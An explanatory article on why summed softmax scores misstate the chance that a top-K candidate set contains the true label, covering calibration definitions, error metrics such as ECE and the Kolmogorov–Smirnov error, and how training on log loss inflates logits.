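# Why softmax confidence overstates the chance that the true answer is in a top-K candidate set, and how calibration corrects it

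## Softmax scores and the candidate sets built from them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of labels. A neural network classifier normally gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Many applications show the user several high-scoring labels instead of a single answer. The sum of those labels' scores is a natural estimate of the chance that the right answer is among them. On new data this estimate is usually too high, though for some networks it is too low.

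### From logits to scores

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per label, called a logit. Logits can be negative, they can exceed 1, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into scores in two steps. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then it divides each result by the sum of all the results. With m possible labels and logits z₁ to zₘ, the softmax score of label j is

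$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

Take a network with five labels, A to E, and one input for which it produces these numbers:

| Label | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Softmax score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.15 | 23.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.61 | 5.0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.98 | 2.7 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| D | 0.29 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| E | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

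The division in the second step makes the scores add up to 1, as probabilities do. Any five logits, even random ones, would give five positive numbers with a sum of 1, so nothing in the arithmetic makes the 0.70 match how often A is the right answer.

Suppose a second network always produces twice the logits of the first, and a third always produces half. For the input above, the top three scores add up to 0.995 for the second network and 0.80 for the third. Yet all three networks rank the labels in the same order on every input, so their top three labels are always the same and contain the right answer equally often. At most one network's scores can match that frequency.

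Real networks show the same sensitivity to scale. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) reports that multiplying a photograph by 0.7 lowers the top score of VGG-16, an image classifier, from 0.92 to 0.88, and multiplying it by 1.3 raises the score to 0.97, although the picture still shows the same thing. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) cites a proof by Hein and coworkers that, for a common family of networks, multiplying any input by a large enough number brings the top score arbitrarily close to 1. The paper adds that the proof matters less in practice than it seems to, because real images have a maximum pixel brightness and a program can easily check for inputs beyond it.

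Softmax scores can also mislead because they must sum to 1. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes a network whose only labels are cat and dog. Given a picture containing both animals, it scores each label 0.5. A reader would take this for uncertainty, but the network may have detected strong signs of both. The network must also split a total score of 1 between cat and dog when the picture shows a cactus. If the true answer is not among the m labels, the full list still has a total score of 1 but no chance of containing that answer.

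Softmax scores still carry information about which inputs are doubtful. Pearce and coauthors looked at how well the top score separates familiar images from images of a kind absent from the training data. On a scale where guessing earns 50% and perfect separation earns 100%, published results for plain softmax scores range from 75% to 99%, and methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. But the scores are not reliable as probabilities. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes softmax outputs as attempts to estimate the probability of each label given the input, with no guarantee that the estimates are good.

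### Two ways to build a candidate set

A candidate set consists of the labels kept as possible answers for one input, taken from the highest score down. There are two common rules for where to stop.

A fixed-K set, which most papers call a top-k set, always holds K labels. In the example, the set is {A, B} for K = 2 and {A, B, C} for K = 3.

A mass-threshold set adds labels until their scores reach a target sum. With a target of 0.9, A alone totals 0.70, A and B total 0.85, and C brings the total to 0.93, so the set holds three labels. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) calls this the naive strategy and also gives a refinement that corrects the overshoot. Because C added 0.08 and the total exceeds the target by 0.03, the refinement drops C at random with probability 0.03/0.08, or 0.375. The set then totals 0.93 with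 probability 0.625 and 0.85 otherwise, for an average of exactly 0.90.

For this input, the plain 90% rule and the rule K = 3 choose the same labels, but they can differ on other inputs. If the scores were 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, a fixed set of three would total only 0.80, while the mass-threshold rule would add a fourth label and reach 0.92. If A scored 0.96, the mass-threshold set would be A alone. Fixing K therefore lets the total score vary between inputs, whereas the mass-threshold rule varies the size of the set to keep the total at or somewhat above its target.

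The total of the softmax scores in the set is its claimed inclusion probability: 0.85 for the top two labels in the example and 0.93 for the top three. Writing C(x) for the candidate set of input x,

$$\text{claimed}(x) = \sum_{j \in C(x)} p_j(x)$$

The inclusion probability, P(Y ∈ C(X)), is the actual chance that the true answer Y is in the candidate set C(X). Estimating it requires many inputs with known answers, whereas the set's total softmax score can be computed from a single input without knowing the answer. The estimate is the fraction of inputs whose set contains the true answer, which papers report as top-K accuracy when K is fixed. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that someone who picks K cannot also pick the error rate in advance and must estimate it from data afterwards.

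Adding the scores is a valid step because an input has only one true label. The events "the answer is A" and "the answer is B" exclude each other, so the probability that either holds is the sum of their probabilities. If every softmax score were the exact probability of its label given the input, the claimed figure would be correct. Any error in the total therefore comes from the scores or from the way the procedure selects among them.

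Such errors leave a fixed-K set unchanged and make only the probability attached to it wrong. They change a mass-threshold set itself, because the scores determine when to stop adding labels. Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*, observe that overconfident scores reach the target too early and leave the set too small. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) tested the effect of making a classifier's scores progressively more overconfident or underconfident. The coverage of mass-threshold sets with a 99% target fell further below that target as overconfidence grew. Under growing underconfidence, the sets expanded to about 80 labels on average, close to the entire list.

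### Who uses them

Doctors have long used candidate sets in the form of differential diagnoses, which are ranked lists of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019) at Google Health built a network that ranks 26 common skin conditions from photographs and medical history. They chose to offer a list because a clinician may take a biopsy if melanoma appears on it, even below a harmless mole. On 3,756 cases, the top-ranked condition was correct 71% of the time, and the top three included the correct one 93% of the time. *Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence App (Aysa) in Dermatological Diagnosis* reports that the skin-diagnosis app Aysa also ranked the correct condition first in 71% of 700 cases, but its top three included it in only 86.1%, and its full list of eight in 95.1%.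 The cases and conditions differ, so these results don't establish which system is better, but they do show that how often the first label is correct doesn't determine how often the top three include the correct one. More recently, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* that support from their model PanDerm improved the differential diagnoses of health workers who are not dermatologists by 16.5% across 128 skin conditions.

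In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) describe an amateur naturalist who could not name a plant unaided but can easily compare it with pictures of a few likely species and choose one. Pl@ntNet, a plant identification service covering 85,000 species, returns a ranked list of species with a confidence score for each, and the caller can limit the list's length. In *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API*, Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) measured how often the first five species include the right one. They did so for 90.1% of Pl@ntNet's own test images, 96.3% of a Swiss collection and 87.6% of a set of smaller images from the platform iNaturalist. Going from one species to five raised the rate by 1.5 points on Pl@ntNet's own images and by more than 15 points on the iNaturalist images. Even a measured inclusion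 probability therefore applies only to the kind of inputs it was measured on.

The third use is narrowing down answer options. Cresswell and coauthors asked people to choose the right label for a photographed object, a Reddit comment or a named entity in a sentence, from a list of 10 or 20. Some participants also saw the three labels that a network scored highest. Those three included the correct label for 95.0% of the photographs, 94.4% of the comments and 98.3% of the sentences. The top label alone was correct for 83.3%, 67.2% and 91.1%, respectively. These participants also saw a measured inclusion rate for the set, but the experimenters withheld the softmax scores.

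### Calibration

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match what happens. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it in terms of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. As a formula, with Ŷ for the predicted label and P̂ for its softmax score,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

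Calibration is separate from accuracy. If five labels are equally common, a network that scores each one 0.20 on every input is useless for prediction but perfectly calibrated. The scores of any three labels add up to an inclusion probability of 0.60, and those three labels include the true one 60% of the time.

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. It groups inputs with known answers into bins by top score, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and plots the fraction of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated network gives points on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Guo and coauthors compared two image classifiers this way on a dataset with 100 classes. LeNet, a small five-layer network, stayed near the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average score was well above its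 accuracy.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compresses the diagram into one number. With n inputs in B bins, of which n_b fall in bin b,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \bigr|$$

where acc(b) is the fraction of correct predictions in the bin and conf(b) is their average top score. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions average a score of 0.95 and 540 of them are right, while the other 400 average 0.60 and 260 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.90, the second 0.65. Both gaps are 0.05, so the ECE is 0.05. The overall averages would have hidden nearly all of this, since the mean score is 0.81 and the overall accuracy 0.80. Mixed patterns of this sort are a real possibility, as *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, points out: one model can be overconfident in one range of scores and underconfident in another.

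ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so a large value can mean either overconfidence or underconfidence. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.515 for the text classifier SetFit on the MASSIVE dataset. SetFit was underconfident there, with top scores clustered between 0.15 and 0.65 and accuracy above 90%.

All these measurements need calibration data, meaning labelled examples not used in training. A large network can get nearly every training example right, so a diagram drawn from those examples would mostly show how well the network had fitted them. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 500 fresh examples, which is enough for a rough overall estimate. If the true inclusion probability is 0.93, an estimate from 500 examples has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If those examples are spread evenly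 over 15 bins, each bin has about 33 and the standard error rises above 4 points, so a modest gap in a single bin may be due to chance.

In the human trial, estimates from calibration data came within three percentage points of the test results. The top three labels contained the truth for 93.5% of photographs in the calibration data and 95.0% in the test data, for 91.5% and 94.4% of comments, and for 97.9% and 98.3% of sentences. These estimates depend on later inputs resembling the calibration data, and the spread in Pl@ntNet's results shows how much a change of images can matter. Anyone who uses calibration data to correct the scores needs separate data to check the correction, just as training data could not be used to check the original scores.

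In the five-label example, the top three labels have a claimed inclusion probability of 0.93. Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 new inputs whose candidate sets all have this claimed probability. If 0.93 were the true probability for each set, about 930 of the sets would contain the right answer, and chance would seldom move the count by more than 16 in either direction. The analyst can test the claim by comparing the actual count with this range.

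## What it means for a candidate set's score to be calibrated

Testing 1,000 sets with a claimed inclusion probability of 0.93 checks calibration only at that value. A network produces many values, so an analyst has to decide which inputs to group before counting how often the answer is in the set. The analyst can group inputs by their top score, the score of one particular label, the whole list of scores, or the sum of the top K scores. Each choice gives a different definition of calibration, and a network can satisfy some and fail others.

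### Six definitions

Let p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎ and so on be the scores sorted from highest to lowest, and Ŷ₁, Ŷ₂ and so on the corresponding labels. C_K is the set of the top K labels, and S_K is the sum of their scores. The conditions below must hold for every label j and every value the scores take.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Top-1 (confidence):} \quad & P(Y = \hat{Y}_1 \mid p_{(1)} = s) = s \\
\text{Top-label:} \quad & P(Y = \hat{Y}_1 \mid p_{(1)} = s,\ \hat{Y}_1 = j) = s \\
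\text{Classwise:} \quad & P(Y = j \mid p_j = s) = s \\
\text{Full multiclass:} \quad & P(Y = j \mid p_1 = q_1, \dots, p_m = q_m) = q_j \\
\text{Within-top-}K\text{:} \quad & P(Y \in C_K \mid S_K = s) = s \\
\text{Top-1-to-}K\text{:} \quad & P(Y = \hat{Y}_r \mid p_{(1)} = s_1, \dots, p_{(K)} = s_K) = s_r \ \text{ for } r = 1, \dots, K
\end{aligned}
$$

Top-1 calibration, the definition from Guo and coauthors given earlier, ignores which label the model predicted. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, show that it can therefore miss large errors. Suppose a model diagnoses half its patients with disease 1 and half with disease 2, always with a score of 0.6. The diagnosis of disease 1 is right 20% of the time, and the diagnosis of disease 2 is always right. Overall, 60% of the diagnoses are right, so top-1 calibration is perfect, yet 0.6 is the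 wrong figure for every patient. Top-label calibration assesses the two diagnoses separately and finds an average error of 0.4. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of this problem in a real image classifier tested on ten kinds of photograph. When its top score was between 0.5 and 0.6, its accuracy nearly matched its average score of 0.545, but it was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another.

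Classwise calibration requires each label's score to match how often that label is correct, whatever its rank. A doctor who reads "melanoma, 0.05" needs this property, because it means that 5% of patients with that melanoma score have melanoma. Full calibration requires the same match for every label, but groups only inputs that share the same complete list of scores.

The relevant definition for candidate sets is within-top-K calibration, which *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines* (Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) states in this form. With K = 1 it is the same as top-1 calibration. The stricter top-1-to-K notion comes from *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026). It requires each of the K scores to be right individually, among inputs with the same K scores. Sun and colleagues equate the case K = m with full calibration,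 but their condition as written is a little weaker because it depends only on the sorted scores, not on which label has which score. If the two diseases above were the only labels, the model's second choice would have a score of 0.4 and be right 40% of the time, so the model would pass the top-1-to-2 test but fail full calibration.

### Full calibration makes the sum exact

If a network is fully calibrated, the sum of its top K scores equals the probability that the true answer is among those K candidates, for every K. Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* and note that earlier work had asserted similar implications without justifying them.

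Start with one particular list of scores q. All inputs with this list have the same top K labels, provided the network breaks ties by a fixed rule, so C_K is one definite set of labels. Because the labels exclude each other, their probabilities add up:

$$P(Y \in C_K \mid p(X) = q) = \sum_{j \in C_K} P(Y = j \mid p(X) = q) = \sum_{j \in C_K} q_j = S_K$$

Full calibration justifies the middle step. Different lists can have the same sum: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 both give 0.9 for the top two. But if the set contains the answer 90% of the time for each list separately, it also does so for any mixture of them. Averaging over all the lists with sum s therefore gives

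$$P(Y \in C_K \mid S_K = s) = E\bigl[\,S_K \mid S_K = s\,\bigr] = s$$

which is within-top-K calibration. The same argument works if one starts from the K sorted scores instead of the full list, so top-1-to-K calibration is also enough, and it secures the sums of fewer than K scores as well.

### Top-1 calibration does not

A model's top score can be calibrated even when the sum of its top two scores is not. For example, a model with three labels might output 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on every input, while its first choice is right 60% of the time, its second 10% and its third 30%. The top score is calibrated, but the top two scores add up to 0.9 and the top two labels contain the answer only 70% of the time. A calibrated top score fixes the total left for the other labels (0.4 here), but not how the model should divide it. The reverse can also happen. If the three choices were right 50%, 40% and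 10% of the time, the top-two sum of 0.9 would be calibrated and the top score would be 10 percentage points too high.

One might hope that classwise calibration would close the gap, since it checks every label. It doesn't, even in combination with top-1 and top-label calibration. Suppose that half of all inputs are of kind A and half of kind B:

| Label | Score, kind A | True frequency, kind A | Score, kind B | True frequency, kind B |
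|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Label 1 always ranks first with a score of 0.50 and is right half the time. Label 2 always scores 0.20 and is right 20% of the time, and the scores of labels 3 and 4 are exact. All three conditions therefore hold. But for inputs of kind A, the top two labels are 1 and 3, whose scores add up to 0.75, and they contain the answer only 65% of the time. The errors on labels 1 and 2 cancel across the two kinds of input when each label is checked separately, but not when the candidate set includes label 2 for one kind and leaves it out for the other.

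### Sets whose size depends on the scores

Within-top-K calibration covers a fixed-K set by definition. Mass-threshold sets are a harder case. Even a network with within-top-K calibration at every K can produce mass-threshold sets that miss their target. Here is a three-label example with a target of 0.90:

| | 80% of inputs | 20% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, highest first | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.04 |
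| How often each choice is right | 90%, 10%, 0% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Labels in the mass-threshold set | 1 | 2 |
| Claimed inclusion probability | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Actual inclusion probability | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The top score matches the top label's accuracy in both columns. The top two scores always add up to 0.96, and the top two labels contain the answer for all of the common inputs and 80% of the rare ones, which averages 96%. All three labels together always contain it. So the network passes the calibration test at K = 1, 2 and 3. However, the mass-threshold rule stops after one label on the common inputs and uses two only on the rare ones, so the 100% coverage from two labels on the common inputs no longer offsets the 80% on the rare ones. Overall, the rule's sets contain the answer 88% of the time.

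Full calibration prevents a mass-threshold set's coverage from falling below the target. Once the complete list of scores is given, the labels in the set are fixed, and the chance that they include the answer equals the sum of their scores, which is at least the target. Because this holds for every list of scores, the average coverage over all inputs is also at least the target. Top-1-to-K calibration is also sufficient if K is at least the size of the largest set, because the rule needs only the sorted scores to decide where to stop.

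Full calibration is nearly impossible to test. With many labels, hardly any two inputs have even similar lists of scores, and Gupta and Ramdas consider full calibration infeasible to verify even with four or five labels. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) write in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that earlier definitions needed a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of labels, required intractable computations, or gave weak guarantees. Their own definition is feasible and covers questions of the form "is the label in this subset?", which is the kind of question a candidate set raises.

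### Measuring the error of a summed score

Within-top-K calibration is much easier to test, because a set either contains the true answer or doesn't. For each test input, the analyst records the sum S_K, along with a 1 if the set contains the answer and a 0 if it doesn't. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) turns top-1 calibration into a yes-or-no problem in this way, and *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022) does the same for the sum of the top K. The analyst then computes the ECE as before, but bins the inputs by S_K and uses each bin's inclusion rate instead of its accuracy. For the model that always outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ECE is 0 at K = 1 and 0.2 at K = 2.

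The measured calibration error depends on how the scores are binned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rahimi and colleagues found that over 90% of top scores exceeded 0.9 and so fell into a single bin. Sums of several scores are larger and must be even more crowded. Within a wide bin, scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) explains that, with unlimited data, a fixed set of bins can therefore understate the error but never overstate it, and that no default number of bins suits every case. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) cites a proof that for any choice of bins there is some network whose binned error is off by at least 0.49, on a scale that ends at 1.

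Narrow bins have the opposite fault: they can inflate ECE. Because ECE takes absolute values, chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Suppose 1,000 candidate sets have perfectly calibrated scores close to 0.93 and are sorted into 15 equally full bins. Chance alone then produces an average gap of about 2.5 percentage points, so the ECE would be near 0.025 even though the network has no calibration error.

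Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *V-ECE* by splitting the data. On one part they fit a curve that predicts how often the answer is correct at each claimed probability, and they use the curve only to judge whether a claim is too high or too low. On the other part they average the claim minus the outcome where the curve lies below the claim, and the outcome minus the claim where it lies above. A wrong judgement can only lower the expected average, so it never exceeds the true error. They compared estimators on 176 two-class models, using labels they generated themselves so that they knew the true error. Most methods that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the mean absolute gap in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the variants of V-ECE. ECE with equally full bins was still about as accurate as the default V-ECE on this measure.

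With the same method, Berta and colleagues also split the error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which ECE does not distinguish. The two parts add up to the total. For claimed inclusion probabilities above one half, the overconfident part is the average amount by which the claims are too high, with all other claims counted as zero. An error of 0.05 for a candidate set could come entirely from overconfidence, or half from overconfidence and half from underconfidence. Lowering every claim would be sensible only in the first case.

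### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov error

Gupta, Rahimi and coauthors do without bins altogether. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error, named after a classical test for comparing two distributions, compares running totals. The analyst sorts the n test inputs by S_K from lowest to highest and goes through them in order, keeping one total of the claims and one of the sets that contained the answer, both divided by n. The KS error is the largest gap between the totals at any point:

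$$\text{KS}_K = \max_{i} \left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{i} \mathbf{1}[\,Y_t \in C_K(x_t)\,] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{i} S_K(x_t) \right|$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the set contains the answer and 0 otherwise. In the earlier ECE example, with its scores now read as sums, 400 sets have a score of 0.60 and 260 of them contain the answer, while 600 have a score of 0.95 and 540 contain it. After the first 400 inputs, the running totals, divided by 1,000, are 0.24 for the scores and 0.26 for the hits. After all 1,000, they are 0.81 and 0.80. The KS error is the largest gap, 0.02, whereas the ECE is 0.05 because each group's score is off by 0.05.

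The KS error is smaller because the low claims are too low and the high claims too high, so the errors offset each other in the running totals. If the claims were too high throughout, the gap would grow until the last input, and the KS error would equal the average error, as Gupta and colleagues point out. It would also equal the difference between the average claim and the overall inclusion rate, which can be computed without sorting. For the top score of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Rahimi and coauthors report that the KS error and the ECE are practically identical before any correction, at 18.48%. After temperature scaling, the KS error is 1.5% and the ECE is 2.4%, probably because some of the remaining claims are too high and others too low, and because chance differences between bins now matter more. The KS error is less prone to such noise. For the 1,000 calibrated sets with claims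 near 0.93, chance would produce a KS error of about 1 point, compared with 2.5 for the binned ECE.

Hegazy and colleagues limit the cancellation by searching for the worst range of claims, with any start and end points. In the example, that range holds only the 600 claims of 0.95, which contribute 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of test inputs, not the number of labels, so it remains practical with thousands of labels. Because each gap is weighted by the share of inputs in the range, a large error on a few inputs still gives a small figure.

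### Coverage of mass-threshold sets

A mass-threshold set needs a separate check, for the reason shown in the three-label example. The usual check subtracts the target from the fraction of sets that contain the answer, so a negative result means coverage is too low. Coverage of 88% against a target of 90% gives −2 points. Coverage should also be compared with the average probability mass in the sets, because the plain rule overshoots its target. If that average is 0.912 in this case, it overstates coverage by 3.2 points. With a larger overshoot, coverage could meet the target and still be lower than the average mass.

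Coverage is an average over all inputs, so it can hide large differences between them. Sets that contain the true answer 99% of the time on one half of the inputs and 81% on the other half have 90% coverage overall. Conditional coverage concerns these differences. Coverage at one target also doesn't guarantee coverage at another, so a network may reach 90% when the target is 90% and fall well short when the target is 99%.

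### Whether the error could be chance

An estimated error above zero does not prove that a network is miscalibrated. Sun and coauthors provide a confidence interval for the top-1-to-K error. They define this error using squared gaps, so its values are not directly comparable with ECE. Their estimator takes the difference between outcome and score for each input, then multiplies the differences of two inputs in the same bin. For a calibrated network, these products average zero, whereas the square of a single difference is never negative and would push the estimate up. The interval's guarantee holds only for K up to 3, but a test of whether the error is zero works for larger K.

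Many studies instead use the bootstrap, which recalculates the error on random resamples of the test data. In simulations with 100 data points, Sun and coauthors found that bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true error 90% of the time did so far less often when the error was small. The two methods also led to different conclusions about a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data. Its estimated top-1 calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which implied that the model was miscalibrated. Sun and coauthors' interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, so the model may be calibrated, but its error could also be as high as 8%.

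## How training pushes softmax scores too high

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn an input into logits, until it makes fewer and smaller errors on labelled examples. The usual measure of error is the log loss, also called cross-entropy. For one example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax score of the true label y:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_y$$

The loss on an example is 0 when the true label's score is 1, 0.105 when it is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5 and 4.605 when it is 0.01. Training changes the weights in many small steps that lower the average loss over the training examples.

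### The minimum of the log loss

On paper, this loss should produce correct probabilities. Suppose that label j is right for a certain input with probability q_j, and the network gives it the score p_j. The average loss is then −Σ q_j ln p_j. Compare it with the loss from outputting the true probabilities themselves. Because ln x is never more than x − 1, the difference satisfies

$$-\sum_j q_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j} \;\ge\; \sum_j q_j \left(1 - \frac{p_j}{q_j}\right) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

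and it is zero only if every p_j equals q_j. The same holds for every input, so the function with the lowest average loss over all inputs outputs the true probabilities. Such a function is fully calibrated, and its top-K sums are exact for every K.

The argument assumes that training can choose any function and that it minimises the loss over all the inputs the classifier will ever meet. The first assumption is false for simple models. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one input number x and two labels. The second label is never right when x is below −1, right half the time between −1 and 1, and always right above 1. Logistic regression, the two-label softmax model whose logit is a straight-line function of x, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. Even with unlimited data, its scores are too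 extreme between −1 and 1 and too cautious outside that range.

For large networks this premise matters less, because calibration requires much less than finding the best function. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a two-label classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its final scores would lower its average loss over all inputs. For example, if predictions with a score of 0.9 are right 80% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 lowers the loss. A deep network could represent a smooth adjustment of this kind with a few extra layers, so training on the right loss would plausibly find it. The second premise is the problem, because training lowers the loss on the training examples, which can be very different from the loss on fresh data when the network has fitted those examples closely.

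### Larger logits

Once a network ranks the true label first on every training example, it can still lower its training loss without changing a single prediction. It only has to enlarge its logits. If all logits are multiplied by b, the loss on one example changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{db}\bigl(-\ln p_y\bigr) = \sum_j p_j z_j - z_y$$

which is the score-weighted average of the original logits minus the logit of the true label. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so the rate is never positive when the true label ranks first. The loss approaches zero as b grows but never reaches it, and a still larger b is always slightly better.

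Take a network with two labels that is right on 100% of its training examples and 90% of fresh inputs. To keep the arithmetic short, let its top score be the same on every input, starting at 0.9:

| b | Top score | Training loss | Loss on fresh data | Top score minus fresh accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.288 | 0.398 | −0.150 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.452 | +0.088 |
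| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.661 | +0.099 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. The loss on fresh data is lowest where the score matches the accuracy on fresh data, at 0.9, but the training loss keeps falling in the rows after that. The loss on fresh data rises in the third and fourth rows because the network gets 10% of fresh inputs wrong, and each mistake adds more loss as the wrong label's score approaches 1.

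A top score of 0.999 is almost perfectly calibrated on the training examples, because the network is right on all of them. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that networks are often very well calibrated on their own training data throughout training. In its experiments, the gap in calibration error between training and fresh data was no larger than the gap in classification error. It also notes that, with endless training, the calibration error of a network large enough to fit all its training examples converges to its error rate on fresh data, which would be 0.10 here.

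### The effect on every K

The table concerns only the top score, but the same enlargement raises the sum for every candidate set. Let A be the sum of e to the power bz_j over the labels in the top-K set, and B the same sum over the labels outside it. The top-K sum is s = A/(A + B), so its log-odds are

$$\ln \frac{s}{1-s} = \ln A - \ln B$$

Differentiating ln A with respect to b gives the average logit inside the set, with each label weighted by its score. Differentiating ln B gives the corresponding average outside. Call these averages z̄_in and z̄_out. Since the log-odds of s change 1/(s(1 − s)) times as fast as s itself,

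$$\frac{ds}{db} = s(1-s)\,\bigl(\bar z_{\text{in}} - \bar z_{\text{out}}\bigr)$$

The set holds the K largest logits, so the average inside is at least as large as the average outside, and the rate is never negative. It is zero only if all the logits are equal or the set contains every label. For the earlier five-label example, the rates at b = 1 are:

| K | Top-K sum s | z̄_in − z̄_out | Rate of change of s |
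|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.05 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 2.28 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 2.55 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 2.61 | 0.08 |

Making all logits 10% larger therefore adds about 0.015 to the top-three sum, slightly less than the 0.017 expected from the initial rate. The top three labels still contain the answer exactly as often, so the increase reduces the error if the sum was too low and increases it if the sum was too high. A mass-threshold set with a 90% target shrinks as the logits grow. It needs three labels at b = 1, but only one when the logits double, because the top score is then 0.94.

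As b grows without limit, every top-K sum approaches 1, unless labels tie for first place. The average overstatement then approaches the fraction of inputs whose top K labels don't include the true answer. The Google Health skin network's top label was the true answer in 71% of test cases, and its top three labels included it in 93%, so its average overstatement on those cases could be at most 29 percentage points for one label and 7 for three.

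Multiplying all logits by the same number above 1 raises every top-K sum, but actual training changes logits unevenly. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) derives a more general result, that the top score rises whenever the top logit's lead over any other label grows. Sums of more than one score can fall when this happens. If label B's logit in the example falls from 1.61 to 0.98, A's lead over B grows and the top score rises from 0.70 to 0.75, but the top-two sum falls from 0.85 to 0.84.

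### Evidence from training runs

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that this growth happens in linear classifiers. If some choice of weights gets every training example right, ordinary gradient descent on the log loss makes the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. This growth is slow, since doubling the weights takes squaring the number of steps. Meanwhile, the direction of the weights settles, so the predicted classes stop changing. If the settled classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually grows without limit too.

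The proof covers deep networks only in special cases, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the validation error from 9.1% to 8.9%, so the accuracies stayed close to the 100% and 90% in the example. Over the same period, the size of the last layer's weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5, and the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. They didn't measure calibration, but excessive scores would produce this kind of rise in loss with nearly constant accuracy.

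In 2017, Guo and colleagues linked miscalibration to overfitting. Late in the training of their 110-layer network for CIFAR-100, the loss on test data began to rise while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They called this overfitting to the loss without overfitting to accuracy. Developers let it happen because the extra training gave them a better classifier. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration error grew with the network's depth and width, but they did not claim that either was a cause.

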